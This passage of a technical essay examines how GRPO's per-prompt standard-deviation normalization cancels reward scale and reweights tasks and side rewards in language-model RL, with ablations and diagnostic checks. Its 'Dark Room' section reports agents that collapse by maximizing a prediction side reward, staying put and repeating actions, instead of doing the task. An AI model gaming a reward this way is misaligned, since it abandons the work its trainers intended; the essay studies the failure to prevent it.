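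Cesista (2025), in *GRPO's Main Flaw*, objects to the cancellation of reward size. In his example of seven attempts, rewards of −1, 0 and 1 give advantages of ±1.08 and 0, and so do rewards of −5, 0 and 5. Cesista argues that in an environment with several tasks the larger numbers carry information, since an agent that earns 5 has consistently got things right. He also reports that GRPO slightly underperformed versions without the division in his multi-task tests, but gives no figures. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the size was worth keeping depends on whether someone chose it deliberately or it is an accident of how each task is scored.

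Dividing by the spread cancels a scale factor only if that factor multiplies each reward the code receives, not just the average over many attempts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a checker that gave the wrong verdict with probability ε. Such a checker shrinks the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by the factor 1 − 2ε. Each verdict is still 0 or 1, so the spread does not shrink in proportion and GRPO's division does not remove the factor exactly, although Hou argues that it does. If half of the answers are correct and ε = 0.1, correct answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, but the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so a correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.8 instead of 1. Losing a fifth of the signal had little effect in practice, as the two runs at that error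 rate kept 91 and 106 percent of the improvement that an accurate checker brought.

### What survives within a prompt

The division preserves the ratios between reward differences within a group. If three answers to one prompt earn 0, 1 and 3, the gap between 1 and 3 is still twice the gap between 0 and 1 after the division. But the advantages in a group always have a standard deviation of 1, which limits how large any one answer's advantage can be.

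Suppose seven of eight answers earn 1 and the last earns x, which is larger. The mean is 1 + (x − 1)/8, so the odd answer lies 7(x − 1)/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 · (x − 1)/8. The factor x − 1 cancels, and the advantage is

A = 7/√7 = √7 ≈ 2.65

The answer gets 2.65 whether it earned 2 or 1,000, and the other seven get −0.38. With mean-centering only, its advantage would be 0.875 in one case and 874 in the other. No answer in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, and in general the limit is √(G − 1), so a group of 64 allows 7.94. (Some code divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. The odd answer then gets 2.47, and the ±1 of tasks A and B becomes ±0.87.)

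A large outlier also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. Suppose a group has one wrong answer that earns 0, six acceptable answers that earn 1 and one excellent answer that earns 2. The advantages are −2, 0 and +2. If the excellent answer earns 1,000 instead, they become −0.381, −0.378 and +2.65. Raising the top reward by a factor of 500 increases the push toward the best answer by about a third, and the update now pushes down each acceptable answer almost exactly as hard as the wrong one.

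In a group of two, even the ratios disappear, because the two rewards lie equally far from their mean and the standard deviation equals that distance. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap between them. Vojnovic and Yun point out that training then amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons, which show which answer is better but not by how much. Raising a gamble's top prize from 3 to 300 would not change any update. Reward sizes matter again as groups grow. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO raises the prompt's expected reward, divided by the standard deviation of its rewards.

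### Disagreement takes the place of payoff

Since a prompt's payoff no longer sets its weight, something else must. For rewards of 0 and 1 there is an exact answer, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the group-standard-deviation identity. It covers the first update on a batch, before the ratio clip has any effect, and leaves out any KL penalty. The derivation takes four steps, for a group in which k of G answers are correct:

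1. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G.
2. Each correct answer has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong answer −k/(Gσ).
3. The update averages each answer's advantage times its direction ∇ log π. If s₊ is the mean direction of the correct answers and s₋ that of the wrong ones, the average is k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋).
4. Since k(G − k)/G² equals σ², the update is σ · (s₊ − s₋).

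The standard deviation that GRPO divides by thus also multiplies the final update. It is zero when all answers get the same reward and largest, at 0.5, when half of them are correct. In the running example, k = 2 and G = 4, so σ = 0.5. The difference between the two directions is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so the average gradient is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for either task. Multiplying by the step size gives the 0.005 in the table.

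Without the division, a reward of 1 gives an update of σ² · (s₊ − s₋), and a reward of c gives c times that. The next table gives the factor in front of (s₊ − s₋) for groups of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Per-prompt normalization, any payoff | Mean-centering only, payoff 1 | Mean-centering only, payoff 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 10.9 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 18.8 |
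| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25 |

If a prompt from task A has four successes and a prompt from task B has one, mean-centering alone gives the B prompt a factor 44 times as large as the A prompt's. With per-prompt normalization, the A prompt has the larger factor, 0.50 against 0.33, because its successes and failures are more evenly split.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is exact for a task with a single weight. In a language model, the length of s₊ − s₋ also varies from prompt to prompt, for instance with how much the correct answers have in common, so σ accounts for only part of the update's size.

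### Groups that produce no update

The first row of the table holds for every method that subtracts the group mean. When all answers to a prompt fail, a payoff of 100 has no effect, because no answer in the group received it. The chance of a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the success rate. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts per problem by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would produce no update. Groups of 64 reduce this to 17 percent. The model always solved or always failed 11 percent of the problems, and for these no group size would help.

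Hou describes an extreme case in which the model answered 0.08 percent of questions correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4 percent of groups of eight would be entirely wrong, and only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step run would change the model. Adding three examples to the prompt did more for training than any reward could, because it raised the success rate to 18.3 percent and gave 80 percent of groups mixed results.

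DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization), a 2025 variant of GRPO, samples more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and fills the batch with mixed groups. The filter makes more of the batch useful, but DAPO still divides by the standard deviation within each remaining group. Neither the filtering nor the division favors a task for having a larger reward, such as 100.

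Group size also affects the average size of the update from a hard prompt. In Bay and Yearick's calculation, at a success rate of 50 percent, a group of eight gives 93 percent of the update that a very large group would. At a success rate of 5 percent, it gives only 54 percent, because most groups contain no successes. Getting 95 percent of the large-group update at that success rate takes a group of 69.

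### What GRPO maximizes instead of average reward

In very large groups, k/G approaches the success rate p and σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by σ then turns the gradient of p into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Summed over all prompts, standard GRPO therefore climbs the total of 2 arcsin √p, while mean-centering only climbs the total of payoff times p. Bay and Yearick credit this reading to earlier work by Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, and add the exact account for finite groups.

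The arcsine objective doesn't depend on the size of the payoff. It weights a small gain in success rate by the current success rate, with a weight of 2 at 50 percent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 percent. Going from 50 to 60 percent raises the objective by 0.20, and going from 5 to 15 percent raises it by 0.34.

Like reward size, the division can change the final policy only if tasks conflict. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 on A and 100 on B, and answering briefly raises the success rate on B from 50 to 60 percent but lowers it on A from 50 to 30 percent. Expected reward rises by 10 on B and falls by 0.2 on A, so the best policy answers briefly. The arcsine objective rises by 0.20 on B and falls by 0.41 on A, so GRPO with large groups trains the policy out of answering briefly, even if an engineer set B's reward at 100 to give B priority in such conflicts.

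### A difficulty bias or a step size

Bay and Yearick recount that Dr. GRPO, proposed in 2025, removes the division to correct the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts, termed a question-level difficulty bias. It also removes a separate division by the length of each answer, so comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO tests two changes at once. Dr. GRPO is almost the same as RLOO, a method whose baseline is the mean reward of the other answers in the group. The advantages in Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G.

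Dividing by the spread biases training toward very hard and very easy problems, substantially in large groups and mildly in small ones. On the success rates from Big-Math, problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time supply 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division. In very large groups, the division raises their share to 24.7 percent. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by one weight, with eight answers per group, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. Hard and easy prompts so often produced groups with all right or all wrong answers, which contribute no gradient, that the division had less effect.

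In the same simulation, after 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Because σ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update. Unless the step sizes compensated for this, part of the advantage came from larger steps rather than from the extra weight on hard prompts.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the division with an argument about curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the gradient changes quickly, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule makes the step inversely proportional to the curvature. The paper analyzes a simplified policy with fixed features and one correct answer per prompt. For this policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Within a single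 step, the curvature is also bounded by a constant times the standard deviation, which is what GRPO divides by. When a prompt's success rate is near 0 or 100 percent, the curvature is small, so the policy can take longer steps.

These two descriptions use the same factor, 1/σ, and can both be true. Which one matters depends on whether the prompts interfere with each other. The convergence proof for standard GRPO assumes that different prompts change the policy in unrelated directions, so each prompt can approach its own optimum and dividing by σ only alters the speed. If prompts pull the same weights in opposing directions, the divisor affects how much one prompt's loss counts against another's gain, which biases training relative to average reward. In measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training fell somewhere between these cases, with the gradients of different prompts nearly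 unrelated at first and increasingly coupled later.

The defense only partly applies to payoffs. Multiplying a prompt's reward by 100 also multiplies its curvature by 100, so a carefully chosen step size would cancel the factor. But if someone chose the factor to reflect how much the task matters, cancelling it removes the weight they meant to give the task.

The same work proposes a way to have both, called IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to its standard deviation. A prompt with half the spread has half the divisor and appears half as often, so on average the updates again point toward higher average reward. In practice, the method estimates the spread from the fraction of correct answers, which ignores payoffs. If it used the standard deviation of the rewards themselves, it would sample task B 100 times as often as an equally difficult task A, which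 would bring back the factor of 100 that the division removed.

### What the ablations found

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* compares three choices of divisor, including none, and subtracts the group mean in every case. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 500 iterations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of eight and three random seeds. All versions used the learning rate that worked best without a divisor, which if anything puts the two versions with a divisor at a disadvantage. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

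| Divisor | GSM8K, easy part | GSM8K, hard part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| One standard deviation for the batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Per-prompt normalization beat no division by 2 to 4 percentage points, and results varied by roughly 1 point between seeds. The versions performed equally for the first 100 iterations. The gap then grew to about 7 points on the hard part by iteration 300 before narrowing.

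With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead disappeared on one training set. The model could already solve 68 percent of the training problems, and late in training the three versions scored 85.9, 85.4 and 86.1 percent on them, in the order of the table. Those scores are effectively tied, because the spread between seeds was 0.6 points. IS-GRPO scored 87.1 percent. On a harder training set, per-prompt normalization finished about 6 points ahead of no division on problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest. That result is weak evidence because it comes from a small test and one run per version, but it suggests that the number of unsolved problems matters more than model size.

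The paper also gives a reason to expect small differences. In a mixed group of eight right-or-wrong answers, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. Nearly all of the published dispute is about a factor of this size. The same division removes a factor of 100 between tasks A and B, and no experiment with rewards of 0 and 1 can show what is lost as a result.

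Hou's comparison at 1 billion parameters also used groups of eight. After 80 steps, standard GRPO answered 52.6 percent of the validation questions correctly, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent. Dr. GRPO's average advantage is smaller than the difference between its two runs. Another of Hou's variants divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. This also cancels the size of the payoff completely, because the mean grows in proportion to it.

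In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems of varying difficulty. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, training became more stable on easy problems and changed little on hard ones. They explain that nearly all rewards on easy data become equal, so the divisor becomes very small and the updates very large. This explanation fits the version they altered, which computed the standard deviation over the whole batch of 1,024 answers. If just one of those answers is wrong, its advantage is about −32. With per-prompt normalization, advantages in a group of eight answers stay between −2.65 and 2.65.

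Liu and colleagues then directly compared dividing by the group standard deviation with dividing by the batch-wide one, subtracting the group mean in both cases. The batch-wide standard deviation performed clearly better, which they attribute to smaller and therefore safer updates. Their result contradicts the ranking in the table above. Neither comparison shows which divisor is better in general, because the two also produce updates of different average size and each team set the learning rate in its own way.

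Unlike right-or-wrong rewards, scores from a reward model can differ by any amount. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with a second model scoring the answers. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus noise. If four answers are about equally good and score 3.01, 3.01, 3.00 and 3.00, dividing by the spread gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two had been right and two wrong, so the update is mostly amplified noise.

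Removing the division improved the results on most measures:

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing, win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Another language model judges the answers in these tests, except in NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to the same request differ in meaning. Li and colleagues saw gains of 3.5 to 5.3 points on AlpacaEval in two further versions that also rewarded variety, though one of them lost 0.9 points on ArenaHard. They report that the division neither helped nor harmed on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. Their experiment is the most relevant to unequal payoffs, because the division discarded real differences in spread between prompts. It supports removing the division when a small spread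 means that the answers are about equally good, but it doesn't show whether to do so for tasks A and B, where the small spread comes from the choice of units.

### Which recipes keep the division

A run described as GRPO may or may not divide by the group's standard deviation. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) writes ten methods in a common notation, including two versions of GRPO from DeepSeek. The version for R1 divides by the standard deviation, but the version for V3.2, from December 2025, does not. The table combines the paper's list with the other recipes described here.

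| Recipe | Divisor |
|---|---|
| GRPO as in DeepSeek-R1 | The prompt's own standard deviation |
| DAPO, GSPO and CISPO (variants from 2025 with different clipping) | The prompt's own standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ Baseline | One standard deviation for the batch |
| Dr. GRPO | None |
| GRPO as in DeepSeek-V3.2 | None |

Fontana and colleagues define the advantage as the centered reward alone and put the division into each token's weight in the loss. Code can use the same arrangement, so the line that computes the advantage may show no division even though one follows later.

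In ms-swift, `scale_rewards` controls this division. According to ModelScope, it defaults to `group`, which normalizes per prompt. The value `batch` uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, and `none` turns the division off. A second setting, `advantage_estimator`, determines whether the batch-wide version uses the raw or the centered rewards. If a configuration file sets neither, the defaults therefore remove the difference between A and B.

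The division also cancels weights deliberately applied to each prompt's rewards. One example comes from training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a KL penalty, this is equivalent to ordinary training in which each prompt's reward is multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate of the best policy. For k = 4, the multiplier is 0.004 for a prompt with p = 0.9 and 2.9 for one with p = 0.1, more than 700 times as large. With right-or-wrong rewards, the multiplier is the same positive number for every attempt at a given prompt, so standard GRPO would cancel it.

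Matrenok and colleagues apply the multiplier through a method that does not divide by the spread, and they handle right-or-wrong rewards in GRPO separately. For graded rewards they use GRPO with its division, because their transformation changes the ratios within a group and the division leaves those ratios intact. An engineer who wants task B to count 100 times as much under per-prompt normalization has to multiply its advantages by 100 after the division, not its rewards before it.

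Setting names and defaults differ between libraries and change between versions, so the safest check is to test the code itself. The test is to put one prompt with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and another with rewards 100, 100, 0, 0 in the same batch, then print the weights that multiply each answer's gradient. If the weights are about ±1 for both prompts, the code divides by the spread within each prompt, which removes the difference in payoff size. If they are ±0.5 and ±50, the code only subtracts each prompt's mean. If they are near ±0.01 and somewhat above ±1, it divides by the spread across the whole batch.

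## Check what happens when rewards of different sizes are added

Many runs score each answer in several ways and add the scores. An engineer might give 10 for success and up to 0.1 for a side signal such as tidy formatting, so that the side signal only decides between answers that are otherwise equal. With per-prompt normalization, the 0.1 can change the policy as much as the 10.

### Why the weights hold inside a group but not across groups

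Let s be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let b be the side signal, between 0 and 1. The total reward is r = 10s + 0.1b, and the GRPO advantage is

Aᵢ = [10(sᵢ − mean(s)) + 0.1(bᵢ − mean(b))] / std(r)

Both terms are divided by std(r), so the intended ratio of 100 holds within every group. But std(r) is computed separately for each group. When all answers in a group fail, the first term is zero and std(r) shrinks to 0.1 · std(b), which cancels the coefficient of 0.1. The next table shows two groups of four answers, with the side signal present in the first and third answer of each.

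| | Two successes, two failures | Four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | 10.1, 10, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 |
| Per-prompt normalization | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Mean-centering only | +5.05, +4.95, −4.95, −5.05 | +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 |

Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.001 would not change the ±1 in the right-hand column. The same is true when all four answers succeed, because success doesn't separate them either.

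Each reward's weight over a whole run therefore depends on how often groups are unanimous. The table shows the average size of each reward's part of the advantage, assuming the side signal splits every group of four evenly, whether or not the answers succeed.

| Success rate | Normalization | Part from success | Part from side signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Per prompt | 0.034 | 0.96 |
| 1% | Mean-centering only | 0.15 | 0.05 |
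| 50% | Per prompt | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 50% | Mean-centering only | 3.75 | 0.05 |

At a success rate of 1 percent, the division makes the side signal 28 times as strong as success. Without the division, success is 3 times as strong as the side signal. Even at a success rate of 50 percent, success is only 6 times as strong as the side signal with the division, compared with 75 times without it.

### The Dark Room experiments

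*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026) tested this in language-model agents. Most of its runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each group consisted of four attempts at the same task.

The side signal rewarded an agent for predicting what it would see next. At each step the model predicted its location, whether objects would be visible and the state of any container. A program compared this with the next observation and computed a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for step t was

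λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1

Over an attempt, these differences add up to λ times the change from the first score to the last. This total is never more than 0.1, which looks harmless next to a reward of 10. This method resembles potential-based shaping, but the guarantee for shaping doesn't apply because Φ depends on the policy's own predictions.

The sum stays small, but the code treated each step's reward as a separate sample instead of normalizing the sum. It computed one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 of them. The rewards for single steps keep varying even when their total hardly does.

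For a group in which every attempt fails, the derivation writes the reward as R = C + λs − p. Here C is the shared task reward, s is the accumulated prediction score (not the success indicator used above) and p is a penalty for invalid actions. The constant C drops out with the mean. If the prediction term supplies nearly all of the remaining spread, λ cancels just as the 0.1 did in the all-fail group above. This predicts that a smaller coefficient won't help, and a sweep with the 4-billion-parameter model bore it out:

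| λ | Peak advantage in all-fail groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | about ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | about ±7.2 | 1.0% |

The same model reached 49.5 percent without the prediction reward. Advantages of 7 to 9 are possible in a pool of 200 steps, where the limit is about 14, but not in a group of four totals, where the limit is below 2.

At λ = 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter agent first improved, to 34.4 percent at step 25. It began to decline around step 45 and solved nothing from step 85 on. The smallest model reached zero at step 30 and the largest at step 65. By the end, their predictions were always correct and every attempt ran to the 50-step limit. When the experimenter replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent, it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93 percent of its actions repeated the previous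 action. An agent that stays put can predict its next observation perfectly. (The name comes from an old puzzle about why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't simply retreat to a dark room.)

The failure reinforces itself because as the agent explores less, it succeeds less often, more groups fail completely, and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. The share of all-fail groups rose to 100 percent and stayed there in two runs that logged it.

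### Which change prevented the collapse

Several runs changed one thing at a time. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates, first averaged over the last six checks during training and then measured on a separate test of 140 games.

| Run | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
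| The same, without all-fail groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| The same, with mean-centering only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-centering only, no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing only the division restored the baseline. The last row shows that the prediction reward still contributed nothing, so the recovery came from changing the normalization rather than from a useful reward signal. Discarding all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it removed 23 to 77 percent of the samples at each step.

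The remedy has to come early. A collapsed run that was switched to mean-centering 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero did not recover in the next 50 steps. By then no attempt succeeded, so there was no task reward to learn from. Fading λ out slowly also failed, but fading it out before the decline began left the agent with a 40.1 percent success rate.

Results from other algorithms support the diagnosis. With the same prediction reward, training collapsed under GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also divides by the spread of rewards within a group, but not under PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, which don't use that division.

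### How far the result reaches

The coefficient λ cancels only while the side signal supplies most of the spread, and the experiments did not measure that share. The penalty for invalid actions was also 0.1 and was added to the same pool. If the penalty had supplied most of the spread, λ would have had no visible effect either, so the flat sweep alone does not show which term drove the advantages. The evidence against the penalty is indirect but fairly good. The baseline runs included the same penalty and never collapsed, and the collapsed agents had become perfect predictors.

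Amplification alone also did not cause a total collapse. A random reward with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, lowered success to 23.4 percent. Total collapse seems to require a side signal that the policy can maximize while ignoring the task.

Success can collapse even without all-fail groups if the task scores in a group vary little compared with the side signal. In WebShop, a simulated online store, attempts earn a score anywhere between 0 and 1, so groups rarely tie exactly. Success there still fell from 60.4 to 1.0 percent with the prediction reward, and mean-centering brought it back to 59.4 percent.

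All the models came from one family, most runs used a single random seed, and training used a quarter of the usual budget. This makes the small differences in the table above uncertain, but not a fall from about 50 percent to about 1 percent. These experiments also differ from a run that normalizes one total per attempt, because that run normalizes the bounded sum. In such a run, the coefficient still cancels in groups where every attempt fails, but the advantages stay much smaller.

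A side signal can act at full strength without doing harm. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 contest problems without answer keys. They rewarded agreement with the majority answer and added at most 0.05 for features of the reasoning. They found the same cancellation in this setting: when all the answers in a group agree, the side signal's coefficient of 0.1 approximately cancels, so the signal acts at full strength. Their better side signal still raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points. However, training lasted only two passes over the 30 problems, which may be too short for a slow failure to appear.

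### Normalize each reward before adding

Adding rewards before normalizing them also loses information about which rewards an answer earned. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In a group of two, GRPO's normalization removes the size of the gap between the totals. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same credit whether it earns one or both.

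Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add the results.
3. Normalize the sums over the whole batch.

With equal weights, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. Some ties remain. If three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights each answer's sum is still zero. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case that GDPO can separate.

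*MO-GRPO* (September 2025) had proposed a similar normalization after showing that GRPO favors whichever reward has the higher variance. It reports that normalizing each reward separately avoided this bias in translation and instruction following.

An engineer who switches to GDPO has to move the weights out of the rewards and apply them after the normalization. If the 10 and the 0.1 stay inside the rewards, the first step cancels both, and the side signal counts as much as success. In the mixed group from the first table, the sums would be +2, 0, 0 and −2, so a failure with the side signal would tie with a success without it. Applying weights of 1 and 0.01 after the first step restores the intended ratio, and a group in which every attempt fails then gets sums of only ±0.01. In the extreme case where every attempt in the batch fails, the third step divides by the batch's spread and scales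 ±0.01 back up to ±1.

In the main comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to call software tools. It earned between −3 and 3 for the correctness of its calls and 0 or 1 for its output format. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
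| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The third row is evidence against removing the division as a general remedy. Removing it helped the ALFWorld agents, but here the model lost the output format entirely. One likely reason is that the correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's. The division lets groups that tie on correctness train the format at full strength, while without it the format reward keeps its smaller raw size. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the share of correctly formatted answers fell below its starting value, and Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The two results are compatible because predicting the next observation was useless for the ALFWorld task, so no longer amplifying that signal did no harm, whereas the tool-calling model had to learn the format.

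GDPO does worse when the side signal is unhelpful. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* includes two runs that normalized the prediction reward separately and capped its part of the advantage at 0.1. Neither collapsed, but on the 140-game test they reached 27.9 and 32.1 percent, below matching baselines of 42.9 and 40.7. Separate normalization gives a side signal the same strength however small its raw differences become.

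### When the easier reward wins anyway

Changing the weights can also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and they clearly exceeded it more often only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

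Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. This gate also prevents the all-fail problem when answers are graded only as right or wrong, because every wrong answer gets a side reward of 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log, recommends gating after four GDPO-style runs failed to beat a gated baseline. Some of those runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about GDPO itself.

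The gate does not address the opposite case, in which every answer is correct. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) give an example with GDPO and groups of eight. If all eight answers are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer gets a score of −2.47 before the batch-wide step. In a group with four correct answers that earn the full length reward and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer can therefore score lower because of a trivial difference in length than a wrong answer does in another group.

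The experiments trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with gated length rewards throughout and an additional gated quality score for writing. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping all gated side rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. The paper's method, CONCUR, keeps each side reward only where it ranks answers in the same order as the main reward, and its default version ignores side-reward differences among answers with a perfect main score. It beat GDPO by more than four points on average for every model. GRPO without the division did not solve the problem, because correct answers still received different rewards depending on their length. GDPO also lost its lead over GRPO, which had the higher average for two of the three models.

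*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice and uses the differences among correct answers. Its method, process-aware policy optimization, normalizes correctness over the whole group and a judge's score for reasoning quality over the correct answers only, then adds the two. A group with no correct answers gets no update, while a group with only correct answers trains on reasoning quality at full strength. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 51.3 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 46.3 percent for GRPO with correctness alone. Multiplying the two scores and normalizing once gave only 46.7 percent, because differences in correctness outweighed differences in quality.

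PAPO scored lowest in mathematics among the seven existing methods that Leng and colleagues tested. They used a length reward as the side signal, which probably explains the contradiction. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score in PAPO with a length signal, accuracy peaked at 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent. Training at full strength on groups where every answer is correct helps when the side signal measures something worth learning. Tan and colleagues did not test PAPO on agents.

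### Measure the weights that training uses

The Dark Room runs logged each reward's average, which doesn't show how much that reward contributes to the differences within a group. The following checks show this for GRPO.

1. **Log each term's share of the within-group spread.** For a total r that includes the term wₖrₖ, the share is Cov(wₖrₖ, r) / Var(r), computed over the same pool of answers or steps that the code normalizes. The shares add up to 1. In the first table, the side signal's share is 0.01 percent in the mixed group and 100 percent in the all-fail group. A negative share means that the term works against the rest of the reward.

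2. **Count the groups in which the main reward ties.** Log all-fail and all-correct groups separately, and also groups in which the main reward varies less than the side signal. A rising share of all-fail groups while the side reward improves is the pattern from ALFWorld. If the code filters out unanimous groups, check which number it compares. A filter that looks for identical total rewards will keep an all-fail group whose side rewards differ.

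3. **Compare effective weights with intended ones.** Split each advantage into its terms, wₖ(rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(r), and average the absolute size of each term over the batch. Repeat the calculation without the divisor. In the example with a 1 percent success rate, the ratio of success to side signal is 3 to 1 without the divisor and 1 to 28 with it. For GDPO, use the weighted terms after each reward's own normalization.

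4. **Look for rewards that measure the same thing.** Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation once for each reward. Two copies of a length reward with a weight of 1 each act like one with a weight of 2. Their correction removes the correlations first, but it scored below GDPO in training reward with two rewards, and it can push a lightly weighted reward in the wrong direction.

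5. **Change the coefficient and look at the advantages.** Pass the two groups from the first table through the code, then divide the side signal's coefficient by 10. If the advantages in the all-fail group stay at ±1, the coefficient has no effect there, and lowering it further won't protect the task reward.

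## Check how reward size is weighed against entropy and KL penalties

Without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, multiplying every reward by the same factor changes how fast a policy learns but not which policy is best. With either one, the factor can also change which policy is best, because the penalty or bonus doesn't grow with the reward. Tasks A and B can then end at different success rates after unlimited training, even if they never conflict. Whether their success rates differ depends on where in the calculation the penalty or bonus is applied.

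### The best policy under a KL penalty

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one prompt, KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y that the policy π itself produces, where π_ref is the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

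The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so the probabilities add up to one. This formula is known as the exponential tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs only the fact that KL is never negative:

1. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
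2. Putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*), for any policy π.
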